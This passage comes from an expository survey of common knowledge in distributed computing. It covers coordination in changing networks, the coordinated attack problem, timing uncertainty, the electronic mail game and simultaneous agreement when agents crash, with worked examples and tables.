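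In a changing network, agents that start at different times may also have to establish a common round count. *Synchronization in Dynamic Networks* (2017) shows that if news from any agent reaches everyone in time proportional to $n$, the agents can all detect in the same round that their counters agree, also in time proportional to $n$. If news always reaches everyone eventually but there is no limit on how long it takes, the agents can still make their counters agree, but they can't all detect it in the same round.

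### Acting within a few rounds of each other

Kuhn and colleagues also study agents who need not act simultaneously but must settle on a common value and act on it within $\Delta$ rounds of the first to act. In the worst case, this saves about $\Delta$ rounds. For any protocol there is a run in which nobody can act before time $n-\Delta-1$. Otherwise, the agents could always wait until $\Delta$ rounds after the latest possible first action and then act together before time $n-1$, which the main theorem rules out.

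In many other runs, a small $\Delta$ saves far more rounds. The possible decision times are $\Delta$ rounds apart, counting back from $n-1$, when everyone is sure to have all the values. An agent may act at $n-1-\Delta$ if it knows that everyone will know the right value at $n-1$. It may act at $n-1-2\Delta$ if it knows that everyone will know at $n-1-\Delta$ that everyone will know at $n-1$, and so on. Each earlier time saves another $\Delta$ rounds but requires one more level of nested knowledge. The agents need only a finite number of levels, which they can often reach early.

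Checking these conditions exactly takes a lot of computation, so Kuhn and colleagues give two simpler protocols. The first works well when one value has a clear majority. At time $n-1-k\Delta$, an agent acts on a value if it has heard at least

$$\lfloor n/2\rfloor+1+\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\Delta$$

copies of it. By the next decision time, every agent has heard all but at most $(k-1)\Delta$ of the values. If one agent meets the threshold, all the others are therefore sure to meet the next, lower one $\Delta$ rounds later.

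Suppose 100 agents all start with the same value and $\Delta=1$. At time 90, the threshold is 87 copies, and every agent must have heard at least 91, even if the adversary chooses the slowest links it can. So they can all act then, nine rounds before simultaneous action would be possible. When one value has a majority that is a fixed fraction of $n$, the protocol saves on the order of $\sqrt{n\Delta}$ rounds.

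The second protocol takes advantage of a small dynamic diameter, which agents don't need to know in advance. At time $n-1-k\Delta$, an agent acts if it has all the values and knows that, for some $D$, the dynamic diameter was at most $D$ up to time $(k-1)D$. In every $D$ rounds of good connections, all the agents have time to learn that the previous $D$ rounds were good, which adds another level of mutual knowledge.

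For 100 agents who are in fact always linked to each other, this gives the following times.

| How close together the agents must act | Time at which they act |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1 |
| Within 10 rounds | 9 |
| Within 1 round | 50 |
| In the same round | 99 |

Allowing the agents to act up to one round apart almost halves the wait. The agents in the third row still all act at time 50, because they have the same information about the network, but they have no guarantee that they will all act in the same round.

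In general, if the dynamic diameter is $D$, the second protocol takes on the order of $nD/\Delta$ rounds before agents can act. Kuhn and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor when $D$ is at most on the order of $\Delta$. For every such $D$, they construct a fixed network of diameter at most $D$ in which this limit holds, whatever the initial values.

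They also show that agents can save only a little time in some networks. If the agents form a fixed line, none can act before time $n-O(\Delta^{0.28}n^{0.72})$. The proof again uses chains of runs that agents can't tell apart, but each step now weakens the conclusion by $\Delta$ rounds, because the next agent may act that much later. The long chains used for simultaneous action are therefore useless here, and most of the proof is devoted to finding short ones.

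### One-way links that change

Oshman also proves the $n-1$ theorem for one-way links, provided the network is strongly connected in every round. The hiding argument is almost the same, with the new agent linked to everyone in both directions before the other links are removed.

Many wireless networks don't meet this condition, because interference can stop messages in one direction but not the other. *Agreement in Directed Dynamic Networks* (Biely, Robinson and Schmid, 2012) assumes only that each round has a single "root", a set of agents who can all reach each other and everyone else, but whom no one outside the set can reach. News from the root gets to the whole network if the root keeps the same members for long enough. An agent outside the root may never be able to tell anyone anything, in which case its discoveries can't become common knowledge.

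Even consensus is difficult under these conditions. Biely and colleagues prove that agents can't be sure of reaching it unless they have an upper bound on $D$, which here is the number of rounds that news from a stable root needs to reach everyone. *Gracefully Degrading Consensus and k-Set Agreement in Directed Dynamic Networks* (2015) proves the same for a model that allows several roots at once. According to *Consensus in Rooted Dynamic Networks with Short-Lived Stability* (2016), even agents who know $D$ can't reach consensus if the root is guaranteed to stay the same for only $D$ rounds or fewer. Agents who don't know $n$ need the root to stay the same for at least $2D$ rounds.

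Schwarz and colleagues find the exact time for a model in which the root eventually stops changing. Before that, a set of agents may look like the final root for up to $D$ rounds. To be sure that a root is final, an agent must therefore see it last for $D+1$ rounds, and it can take another $D$ rounds to learn what the network looked like in the last of these. The total is $2D+1$ rounds, about half the $4D+1$ of the best earlier algorithm. This is close to the limit for confirmations, although here nothing travels back to the source.

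A more general lower limit is the dynamic radius, the number of rounds until at least one agent has reached everyone. *On the Radius of Nonsplit Graphs and Information Dissemination in Dynamic Networks* (2019) proves that no deterministic protocol can ensure that every agent finishes consensus before then.

The actual time can be much longer. *Time Complexity of Consensus in Dynamic Networks Under Oblivious Message Adversaries* (2022) considers an adversary that must pick each round's network from a fixed list. For some lists, consensus is possible but takes at least on the order of $n\cdot 1.3^n$ rounds. With $n = 50$ agents, that is about 25 million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

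## When messages can be late or lost

Most of the results so far rely on messages arriving within a known time. If messages can get lost or take arbitrarily long to arrive, two agents with a link in each direction can't gain common knowledge of anything by exchanging messages, even though their network has diameter 1.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals camp on hills above a valley, with the enemy between them. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have made no plans, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured.

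General A sends the message "Attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B does, so A won't attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement got through, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A can't tell whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of nested knowledge, but the general who sent the last message never knows whether it arrived.

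Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough. Suppose the generals follow a fixed rule under which neither attacks without the other, and neither attacks if no message gets through. Then they never attack, however many messages arrive.

1. If no messages arrive, they don't attack, by assumption.
2. Suppose they never attack after $k$ deliveries, but in some run they attack after $k+1$. Compare this with a run in which the last of those messages gets lost, along with everything sent after it. Its sender receives exactly the same messages in both runs, and so attacks in both.
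3. The generals only attack together, so the receiver attacks too. They have then attacked after only $k$ deliveries, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof applies even on a night when every messenger arrives, because the generals can't rule out the runs in which one doesn't. It also assumes that the generals stay put if they hear nothing, since generals who had agreed the day before to attack at dawn could do so without sending any messages.

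### Messages that add no common knowledge

The same argument works for any fact and any group of two or more agents. Halpern and Moses say that communication is not guaranteed if two conditions hold. First, it is always possible that no more messages will arrive. Second, if an agent has received no messages for a while, then for all it knows, no other agent has received any in that time either.

Let $r$ be any run of such a system, and let $r^-$ be a run with the same initial states and clock readings in which no messages have arrived by time $t$. Then for every fact $\varphi$,

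$$(r,t)\models C\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (r^-,t)\models C\varphi.$$

The proof removes the delivered messages from $r$ one at a time, starting with the last. Each removal leaves at least one agent's local state unchanged, and if an agent has the same local state at two points, $\varphi$ is common knowledge at both or at neither.

Agents can still gain common knowledge in ways that don't depend on messages. If they share a clock, for example, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

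The result also holds if every message is sure to arrive but there is no limit on how long it takes. At any given time, all the messages could still be on their way, so the agents can't rule out a run in which none has arrived. Adding links doesn't help. Even if 1,000 agents are all linked to each other, an update reaches everyone in one round, and everyone confirms it to everyone else in the next, it never becomes common knowledge.

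### A message that may take a minute

A time limit alone isn't enough either, as another example from Halpern and Moses shows. Suppose A sends B a message that the bridge is down. It is common knowledge that the message arrives either at once or after exactly one minute. The message doesn't include the time A sent it, and B couldn't have predicted that time. Let $s$ be the fact that A has sent the message. A sends it at 12:00, and it arrives at 12:01.

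| Statement | True from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B knows $s$ | 12:01 | The message arrives |
| A knows that B knows $s$ | 12:01 | A has to allow for the full minute |
| B knows that A knows that B knows $s$ | 12:02 | A might have sent the message at 12:01, and would then have to wait until 12:02 |
| A knows that B knows that A knows that B knows $s$ | 12:02 | B might have received the message at 12:01, and would then have to wait until 12:02 |

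In general, if the delay is either zero or $\varepsilon$ and A sends the message at time $t_S$, then

$$(K_AK_B)^k\,s \;\text{ first holds at time }\; t_S+k\varepsilon.$$

Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another $\varepsilon$. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it, even if $\varepsilon$ is a millisecond and they gain a thousand levels every second.

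A chain of runs gives the same result, as it did for the six agents when updates carried neither origin nor time. Every two steps along the chain move A's sending time a minute later, so for any time of day, the chain reaches a run in which A hasn't sent anything by then.

Suppose that the agents share a clock and A adds "It is 12:00" to the message. In every run where A sends this message at 12:00, B has it by 12:01, so by the induction used for known networks it is common knowledge at 12:01, which is $t_S+\varepsilon$. The agents need the time stamp as well as the clock, because the chain compares runs at the same time of day and a clock alone wouldn't break it.

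The time stamp would be unnecessary if every message took exactly one minute, because the problem is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. A link that always takes an hour is better for gaining common knowledge than one that takes either no time or a millisecond.

### Why nearly simultaneous isn't enough

Common knowledge must begin for everyone at the same instant. With a shared clock and a time stamp, A and B can both recognise 12:01 as that instant. Without the time stamp, A can count only from when it sent the message and B only from when the message arrived, and neither knows how long delivery took.

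Real clocks never agree perfectly, and Halpern and Moses prove that even a tiny uncertainty about timing prevents agents from gaining new common knowledge. Suppose that in any run, any one agent's entire history could have happened slightly later without any agent noticing. Take a run $r$ at time $t$, and let $r'$ be a run in which agent A's history happens $\delta$ later while everyone else's stays the same.

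- B has the same local state in $r$ and $r'$ at time $t$.
- A's local state in $r'$ at time $t$ is the one it had in $r$ at time $t-\delta$.

So a chain of two lines leads from $(r,t)$ to $(r,t-\delta)$. Repeating this step leads back to time 0, so anything that is common knowledge at time $t$ was already common knowledge at the start. Small uncertainties about when agents start and how long messages take are enough for this argument.

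More messages don't fix the problem, even if the agents timestamp them with their own clocks. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) compares two runs. In one, messages from A to B take one second and replies take two. In the other, messages take two seconds, replies take one, and B's clock is a second further behind than in the first run. The agents see the same clock readings in both runs, so although they can measure the three-second round trip, they can't tell how it divides between the two directions.

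The shared clock in the earlier proofs is therefore an idealisation. Agents can sometimes still safely assume that a fact is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call this assumption internally consistent if nothing the agents ever observe could contradict it. The muddy children can assume they all understood their father at the same instant, because they will never find out otherwise.

However, small timing gaps can matter for what agents do. If two copies of a database record a transaction at slightly different times, anyone who reads both between those times gets conflicting answers. Whether a robot can safely stop a few milliseconds after the others depends on the girder.

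### Weaker forms of common knowledge

If a group can't have common knowledge, it may be able to have something weaker that is still enough for its task. To define these weaker states, it helps to describe common knowledge as a state $X$ in which everyone knows both $\varphi$ and that $X$ holds:

$$X \equiv E(\varphi\wedge X).$$

Common knowledge is the weakest of the several states that satisfy this equation, meaning that all the others imply it. Replacing $E$ with a less demanding condition gives a weaker form of common knowledge.

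| Form | When each agent must know $\varphi$ and that the state holds | What is enough to attain it | Joint action it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within $\varepsilon$ | At some point in a shared interval of length $\varepsilon$ | Arrival times that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ | Everyone acts within $\varepsilon$ of each other |
| Time-stamped | When its own clock shows $T$ | A delivery limit and clocks that roughly agree | Everyone acts at $T$ on their own clock |
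| Eventual | At some time in the run | Every message arrives sooner or later | If anyone acts, everyone does at some time |

**Common knowledge within $\varepsilon$.** Suppose a broadcast reaches every agent between $L$ and $L+\varepsilon$ after it is sent. Then, once a time $L$ has passed, the fact that someone sent it becomes common knowledge within $\varepsilon$. In the example with the one-minute delay, this happens as soon as A sends the message. If A acts on sending it and B acts on receiving it, they act at most a minute apart. If A waits 30 seconds before acting, they act exactly 30 seconds apart, because the message arrives 30 seconds either before or after A acts.

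In a larger network, $\varepsilon$ can grow with the source's eccentricity. In the six-agent network with up to three rounds per link, agents that act when they receive an update from D may act up to 15 rounds apart. A larger permitted gap makes the task easier, as it did for the agents in changing networks who had to act within $\Delta$ rounds of each other. But no finite gap is large enough if messages can take arbitrarily long.

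Silence can produce this form of common knowledge even on a link that loses messages. In an example from Halpern and Moses, two agents with synchronised clocks send each other "OK" every second, but each stops if an expected "OK" doesn't arrive within a second. If one of A's messages gets lost, B notices first and stops sending, and A notices B's silence one second later. Both agents therefore learn that a message has failed within a second of each other.

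An agent that discovers an update could use this system to signal it by deliberately falling silent, since silence can't get lost. But every lost message causes a false alarm.

**Time-stamped common knowledge.** Suppose that messages take at most 50 milliseconds and clocks differ by at most 5. A writes the time on its message, and each agent acts when its own clock shows 55 milliseconds after that time. The message must have arrived by then, and the agents act at most 5 milliseconds apart. The gap between their actions depends on how well their clocks agree, and the delivery limit affects only how long they wait.

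If the clocks always show the same time, time-stamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge at time $T$. The "clock" can also be a count of completed phases. Agents that finish phase 2 of a protocol at different times can all act on what they know at the end of that phase.

If messages always arrive, but with no limit on how long they take, an agent that receives a broadcast knows that everyone else has received it or will. This is called **eventual common knowledge**, and it is enough for tasks such as updating every copy of a file at some point.

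When messages can get lost, agents can attain eventual common knowledge only if they would have attained it without any messages arriving. Halpern and Moses use this to prove that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack sooner or later. The proof again removes delivered messages one at a time.

This is true even if the messengers keep arriving and the generals exchange acknowledgements forever. Every finite level of knowledge about A's wish to attack then holds at some time, but eventual common knowledge of it never does. For eventual common knowledge, the definition by the equation is therefore stronger than the infinite list of levels.

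### Agreement without clocks

Some tasks require agents to coordinate relative to the messages they exchange, not in real time. For example, a group may want to save its overall state so that it can restart from there after a failure. If B's record shows that it received a message from A, A's record must show that it sent that message. A set of moments, one for each agent, is a consistent cut if it never includes the receipt of a message without its sending. Agents without clocks can't tell a consistent cut from a real instant.

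Panangaden and Taylor (1992), in *Concurrent common knowledge*, replace "at the same time" with "on the same consistent cut". An agent concurrently knows $\varphi$ if it knows that $\varphi$ holds on some consistent cut of the current run that passes through its current state. Write $P_i\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ holds on such a cut for agent $i$". Concurrent common knowledge is then the weakest state $X$ with

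$$X \equiv \bigwedge_i K_iP_i(\varphi\wedge X).$$

It allows actions that either all agents take immediately after the same consistent cut or none of them take. Saving a record of the group's state is one example.

Agents can attain it by flooding if messages on each link arrive in the order they were sent. An agent that knows $\varphi$ sends a marker on all its links, and every other agent forwards the marker when it first arrives, before receiving anything else. Each agent's place in the cut comes just after it has sent its markers. Any ordinary message it sends later arrives behind the marker, so no agent receives that message before its own place in the cut. The first agent must also be able to keep $\varphi$ true until it has finished sending its markers.

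A second protocol doesn't need messages to arrive in order. One agent, the coordinator, tells all the others to prepare, waits for their replies and then tells them to resume. In a network of $n$ agents with diameter $D$, this takes at most about $3nD$ messages, but the other agents may not send ordinary messages between replying and resuming.

Which protocol uses fewer messages depends on the network. If 1,000 agents are all linked to each other, flooding the marker can take almost a million messages, compared with about 3,000 for the second protocol. In the doubling network with 1,000 agents and diameter 10, flooding takes about 2,000 messages, while the second protocol may need up to 30,000.

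Panangaden and Taylor also show how the flooding protocol can keep copies of data consistent. If one agent sends a series of updates this way, every agent applies them in the same order, and the sender doesn't have to number them. But updates from two different agents can still reach other agents in different orders.

A fact can be concurrent common knowledge among agents even if some of them don't know it. If A sends B one message on a reliable link that keeps messages in order, the message's arrival becomes concurrent common knowledge between them. But if delivery can take arbitrarily long and B never replies, A never knows that the message has arrived, only that it has arrived on some consistent cut through A's current state.

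### Being sure enough to act

On a link that loses messages, agents may have to settle for a probabilistic form of common knowledge. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced one such form, common $p$-belief, in 1989. A fact is common $p$-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on without end.

Suppose a link loses one message in 1,000, and A sends B one message saying that the bridge is down. If B receives it, B is certain A sent it. A is 99.9% sure B received it. So when the message arrives, the news is common 0.999-belief between them, although it will never be common knowledge.

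Whether this is enough depends on what the agents stand to gain or lose. If each agent gains 2 points when both act and loses 4 when it acts alone, acting is worthwhile when $2p-4(1-p)>0$, that is, when the probability $p$ that the other acts is more than 2/3. The agents can therefore follow a simple rule in which A acts after sending the message and B acts if it arrives.

Adding acknowledgements can make this worse. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who have many levels of nested knowledge but still can't coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with players called Lizzi and Joanna.

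Suppose Lizzi and Joanna can each stay or go. Conditions are bad with probability 51% and good with probability 49%. Each player gains 2 points if both stay in bad conditions or both go in good conditions. A player who goes alone loses 4 points, and all other payoffs are 0. Only Lizzi learns what the conditions are. If they are good, her computer emails Joanna's, and both computers automatically confirm every message they receive. Each message has a small probability $q$ of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

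1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she stays.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are bad or the first message got lost. With $q=0.001$, bad conditions are about 1,000 times as likely. Lizzi stays in that case, so Joanna stays too.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message got lost, with probability $q$, or Joanna's confirmation did, with probability $(1-q)q$. The chance that it was Lizzi's message is

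$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)q}=\frac{1}{2-q}>\frac12.$$

Joanna stays in that case. Lizzi therefore stays too, because going would give her less than an even chance of gaining 2 and more than an even chance of losing 4.

The same calculation then applies to Joanna after one message, to Lizzi after two, and so on, so they never go, however many messages arrive. With $q=0.001$, the computers send 1,000 messages on average when conditions are good. The players stay at home even with the hundreds of levels of nested knowledge they usually reach.

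Without the automatic confirmations, Lizzi and Joanna could have used the simple rule above. Lizzi would be 99.9% sure that Joanna had the message, and her expected gain from going would be $0.999\times2-0.001\times4=1.994$. The confirmations remove this confidence, because whenever one doesn't arrive, the player waiting for it thinks her own last message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost.

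One way to avoid the paradox is therefore to limit the exchange of confirmations. Another is to commit the players to a rule in advance. If a designer programs Lizzi to go whenever conditions are good and Joanna to go whenever the first message arrives, they succeed 99.9% of the time when conditions are good, even if their computers keep exchanging confirmations. The paradox arises because each player reconsiders after seeing how the exchange ended.

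Other replies concern how the players reason. The argument assumes that players carry out every step of the induction and commonly believe each other to be rational. Real people may do neither, so they may well decide to go after a long exchange of messages.

*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when message timing is more realistic. The conclusion also applies to more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once. It may still apply even if players can choose whether to communicate.

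### Common knowledge at different times

Under the usual definition, nothing said in a video call with small, varying delays ever becomes common knowledge among the participants, even if no message is lost. This can seem odd, because the participants can afterwards safely act on what was said. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore propose a new definition, under which agents can reach common knowledge at different times.

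For each agent $i$, choose an event $\psi_i$ that the agent always notices when it happens, such as sending or receiving a particular message. Write $K_{i@\psi_i}\varphi$ if $\psi_i$ happens at some time in the run and agent $i$ knows $\varphi$ whenever it does. If $E_{@\psi}\varphi$ means that this is true of every agent, the new definition is

$$C_{@\psi}\varphi = E_{@\psi}\varphi\wedge E_{@\psi}^2\varphi\wedge E_{@\psi}^3\varphi\wedge\cdots$$

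In the example with the one-minute delay, A knows *when it sends the message* that B will know *when the message arrives* that A knew its content *when sending it*, and so on without end. The message's content therefore becomes common knowledge, in the new sense, between A as it sends the message and B as it receives it. The same would be true of a letter sent by carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours, as long as the pigeon always arrives.

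The chosen events must co-occur, meaning that in every run either all of them happen, possibly at different times, or none do. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if $\varphi$ is true in every run where one of the events happens, then co-occurrence is necessary and sufficient for $\varphi$ to be common knowledge in the new sense whenever any of them happens. If messages can get lost, sending and receiving don't co-occur. Lizzi and Joanna therefore don't have common knowledge under the new definition, which is the right result because they can't act as if they had it.

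If nothing changes over time, the new definition is the same as the old one. It also keeps several of the old one's consequences, including a version of Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior can't agree to disagree.

It permits some joint actions too. Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown, and each has to start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives within one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks, so they can't have common knowledge in the old sense before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. In the new sense, they have common knowledge of the good conditions, the first general when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives. Each can start preparing at that point, and they can attack together because they both see the sun go down.

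Other cases require more care in choosing the events. In another example, A must begin an attack by period 49 and B by period 99, and A's message may take anywhere from 1 to 100 periods. Sending the message isn't enough for A to attack safely, because B might receive it too late. But B's replies always arrive three periods after the time shown on B's clock when it sends them. B therefore attacks only if the message arrives by period 46 on B's clock, and replies at once. A attacks only after receiving that reply, which comes by period 49.

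Gonczarowski and Moses show that, in all such games where a failed attack has a payoff of minus infinity, one strategy does at least as well as any other that avoids failed attacks. Under this strategy, each player sends all available information and attacks as soon as there is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both players' events happen before their deadlines. If the payoff of a failed attack is finite, a similar result holds with common $p$-belief, relaxed in the same way.

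The new definition also applies to flooding. Suppose that in every run the network is strongly connected, every agent forwards updates, and every message arrives eventually. If one agent has an update, all the others will get it, so the events of first having the update co-occur. Each agent therefore joins in the common knowledge as soon as the update reaches it. If messages take one round, the last agent joins within $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, even if nobody has a map of the network. B's uncertainty about whether A could reach C directly prevented common knowledge in the old sense at time 1, but it makes no difference in the new sense, because C gets the update in either network.

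The agents still can't use this to act at the same instant. The generals could do so because they could both see the sunset, and three robots carrying a girder would need a similar signal.

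## When agents crash or send false reports

Suppose the agents again share a clock and every message arrives in one round, but up to $f$ agents may fail. The simplest failure is a crash. In the round when an agent crashes, its messages may reach only some of its out-neighbours, and after that it sends nothing. A lying agent keeps running but sends false messages.

### How one crash changes the distances

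In the six-agent network, any single crash leaves some agent unable to send messages to the others or to receive messages from them. If C crashes, D can still send to E, but no message can reach D.

Six agents on a two-way ring stay connected after any one crash, but the diameter rises from 3 to 4 because the other five form a line. Two crashes can split the survivors into two groups. In general, the survivors of $f$ crashes are sure to stay connected only if the network is $(f+1)$-connected, meaning that it stays connected whichever $f$ agents we remove.

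The diameter must therefore be taken over the agents that remain, but an update can take longer than even that diameter to reach them all. Suppose A, one of the six agents on the ring, discovers an update and crashes in round 1 after sending it to only one neighbour. The five survivors form a line, and the update has to travel its whole length, so the last survivor gets it at time 5, one round more than the line's diameter. *Agreement Tasks in Fault-Prone Synchronous Networks of Arbitrary Structure* (2024) describes the same case for a ring of $n$ agents, where the update takes $n-1$ rounds.

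If failures split the network, the agents can at best agree within each remaining part. Chlebus, Kowalski and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus in Networks Prone to Link Failures*, study this case for two-way links, treating a crash as the failure of all an agent's links. They define a network's "stretch", which depends on the number of parts and the diameter of each. Their fastest protocol takes two rounds more than the stretch, and the agents don't need to know the stretch in advance.

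### Why the survivors may need f + 1 rounds

In a complete network, every agent can send to every other, so without crashes an update reaches everyone in one round. Each crash can delay this by one round. Suppose at most $f=3$ agents can crash. A discovers the update and crashes in round 1 after telling only B, B crashes in round 2 after telling only C, and C crashes in round 3 after telling only D. After round 3, D is the only surviving agent with the update. No more agents can crash, so D tells everyone in round 4.

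By time $f+1$, then, either every survivor has A's update or none of them ever will. This is true in every run, so if the survivors have the update, it is common knowledge among them by the same induction as for known networks. (With crashes, "everyone" means every agent that is still running.)

The agents often can't have common knowledge sooner, even if none of them crashes. With four agents and $f=1$, all four have A's update at time 1, but B can't rule out that A crashed after telling only B, leaving C and D without the update. B therefore doesn't know that everyone has it, so $E^2$ fails.

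For larger $f$, the proof uses a chain of runs, as it did for changing links. To change one message without the survivors noticing, the recipient crashes before passing anything on. Hiding that crash may take another crash in the following round, and so on. The chain can continue up to time $f$, but hiding a message until time $f+1$ would take one more crash than the $f$ allowed. When $f$ is as large as $n-1$, the minimum is $n-1$ rounds rather than $f+1$, because a lone surviving agent has nobody to coordinate with.

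### Waiting for a clean round

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) determines exactly how long the survivors must wait in each run, depending on which agents crash and when. The analysis uses clean rounds, in which no survivor notices a new crash. If the agents send everything they know in every round, all survivors hear from the same agents in a clean round, so they end it with the same information about the starting values. With at most $f$ crashes, at least one of the first $f+1$ rounds must be clean.

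The starting values that the survivors still know about become common knowledge once it is common knowledge that *some* round was clean. A clean round alone doesn't guarantee this, because an agent may not know that the round was clean for the others.

Early crashes can bring this forward. Let $c_r$ be the number of agents that at least one survivor of round $r$ has noticed are missing by the end of that round. Define the waste as

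$$W=\max_{r\ge1}\,\max(0,\;c_r-r).$$

If $f\le n-2$, the starting values become common knowledge at exactly time

$$f+1-W.$$

It is called waste from the point of view of an adversary who wants to delay the agents as long as possible. The adversary needs one new crash per round so that no round is clean. If survivors notice two crashes in round 1, the adversary has used one more than it needed, and the wait is one round shorter.

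### Four agents and one crash

Suppose A, B, C and D are all linked to each other and at most two of them can crash. A discovers at time 0 that the bridge is down, then crashes in round 1 after telling only B. Nobody else crashes.

- **Time 1.** B has the update. C and D have heard nothing from A, so they know it has crashed. B doesn't know this yet.
- **Time 2.** B has told C and D about the bridge, and they have told B about the crash. All three survivors have the update, but C can't rule out that B crashed in round 2 after telling only C. So C doesn't know that D knows, and $E^2$ fails.
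- **Time 3.** The update is common knowledge among B, C and D, and they can act together.

If it had been common knowledge that only one agent could crash, C could have ruled out a crash by B, and the three could have acted at time 2.

If only one agent crashes, the wait is never shorter, because $c_r-r$ is at most zero. With the same limit of two crashes, different runs give the following times.

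| What happens | Waste | Common knowledge at |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody crashes | 0 | 3 |
| A crashes in round 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A crashes in round 1 and B in round 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B crash in round 1, and a survivor notices each crash | 1 | 2 |

In the last case, C and D tell each other in round 2 which agents are missing. Each then knows that no more crashes are possible and that the other knows this too. *Revisiting Simultaneous Consensus with Crash Failures* (Moses and Raynal, 2008) explains why more crashes can mean less waiting. An agent that has crashed stays crashed, but one that is still running may crash in the next round.

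### Turning the analysis into a protocol

Moses and Raynal also give a simple protocol that acts at the earliest possible time in every run:

1. In each round, every agent sends all the others its current choice of value and the names of the agents it knows have crashed. It then adopts the smallest value it has received.
2. In round $r$, each agent counts the crashes from earlier rounds that it now knows about. If there are $x$ of them, it calculates $r+f-x$, which is called its horizon.
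3. The agent acts at the end of the first round whose number equals the smallest horizon it has calculated so far.

A clean round must have happened by the horizon, because there are $f-x+1$ rounds from round $r$ to round $r+f-x$, and the survivors can discover at most $f-x$ more crashes. In the four-agent run, the horizon is 3 in both of the first two rounds, so the survivors act at time 3. If A and B both crash visibly in round 1, the horizon drops to 2 in round 2.

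Agents need the names of crashed agents to act early. *Optimality of Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement with Limited Information Exchange*, by Alpturer, van der Meyden and colleagues, studies protocols in which agents share less. If they share only the set of starting values they have seen, they must always wait until time $\min(f+1,\,n-1)$. Having each agent also count the messages it fails to receive helps only an agent that hears from nobody else.

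Moses and Tuttle (1987), in *Programming Simultaneous Action Using Common Knowledge*, give a general method for designing such protocols. The designer first writes a protocol containing explicit tests, such as "if it is common knowledge that some agent started with this value, act on it", then replaces each test with a calculation that an agent can do with its own information. In every run, not only the worst one, agents using the resulting protocol act as early as they could under any protocol. The calculation can be very hard. Alpturer and colleagues note that no efficient way to do it is known when faulty agents may fail to send or receive some messages without crashing.

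The wait also depends on what the agents can assume about crashes. Suppose $f=10$. If agents always crash at least two at a time, crashes can occur in at most five rounds, so six rounds are enough instead of 11. If at most one agent can crash per round, there is never any waste, and the agents must wait 11 rounds in every run.

Some joint actions are always quick because they depend on the crashes. Dwork and Moses describe bivalent agreement, a task in which agents must simultaneously choose 0 in at least one run and 1 in at least one other. They can choose 0 if survivors noticed all $f$ possible crashes in round 1, and 1 otherwise. Whether this happened is always common knowledge at time 2, but the choice gives agents no information about the bridge.

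Agents can usually finish much sooner if they must reach the same decision but need not do so at the same time. Moses and Raynal report that if $c$ agents actually crash, ordinary agreement takes at most $\min(c+2,\,f+1)$ rounds. With $f=10$ and no crashes, this bound is two rounds, compared with 11 for simultaneous agreement.

### Crashes in other networks

When some agents aren't directly linked, both the number of crashes and the shape of the network matter. In *Synchronous t-resilient Consensus in Arbitrary Graphs*, Castañeda, Fraigniaud and colleagues account for both by adapting the definitions of eccentricity and radius. They assume that links are two-way, that all agents know the network, and that it has enough links for the surviving agents to stay connected.

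Take an agent $v$ and consider every possible pattern of at most $f$ crashes. Leave out those in which $v$ crashes before its news can reach any agent that keeps running. For each of the others, count the rounds until every agent that never crashes has heard from $v$. The largest of these counts is $\mathrm{ecc}(v,f)$, and

$$\mathrm{radius}(G,f)=\min_v\,\mathrm{ecc}(v,f).$$

With $f=0$, these are the ordinary eccentricity and radius. In a complete network with $f\le n-2$, both equal $f+1$.

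For example, suppose nine agents stand in a line, each linked to its neighbours, and a tenth agent, the hub, is linked to all of them. At most one agent can crash. The hub's ordinary eccentricity is 1. But if the hub crashes in round 1 after reaching only the agent at one end, its update takes eight more rounds to reach the other end, so $\mathrm{ecc}(\text{hub},1)=9$.

The middle agent does better. If the hub crashes at once, the middle agent's update travels along the line and reaches both ends at time 4. If the middle agent crashes after reaching one neighbour, that neighbour passes the update to the hub, and everyone has it at time 3. The worst case is therefore time 4, and no agent has a lower one.

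| Source of the update | Eccentricity with no crashes | With at most one crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1 | 9 |
| Middle of the line | 2 | 4 |
| Any agent on a two-way ring of six | 3 | 5 |
| Any agent in a complete network of ten | 1 | 2 |

Someone choosing where to introduce an update should therefore pick the hub if agents can't crash, but the middle agent if one might.

Castañeda and colleagues prove that at time $\mathrm{ecc}(v,f)$, either all the agents still running have heard from $v$ or none of them has. So any update from $v$ that the survivors hold at that time is common knowledge among them. $\mathrm{ecc}(v,f)$ thus replaces the ordinary eccentricity, which gave this time when no agent could fail.

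They also prove that agents can agree on *some* agent's starting value in $\mathrm{radius}(G,f)$ rounds. In the example, the agents flood for four rounds, then adopt the middle agent's value if they have it and the hub's otherwise. If the middle agent crashed before telling anyone, the hub can't have crashed too, so everyone has the hub's value. The agreement is simultaneous because all the agents decide in the same round.

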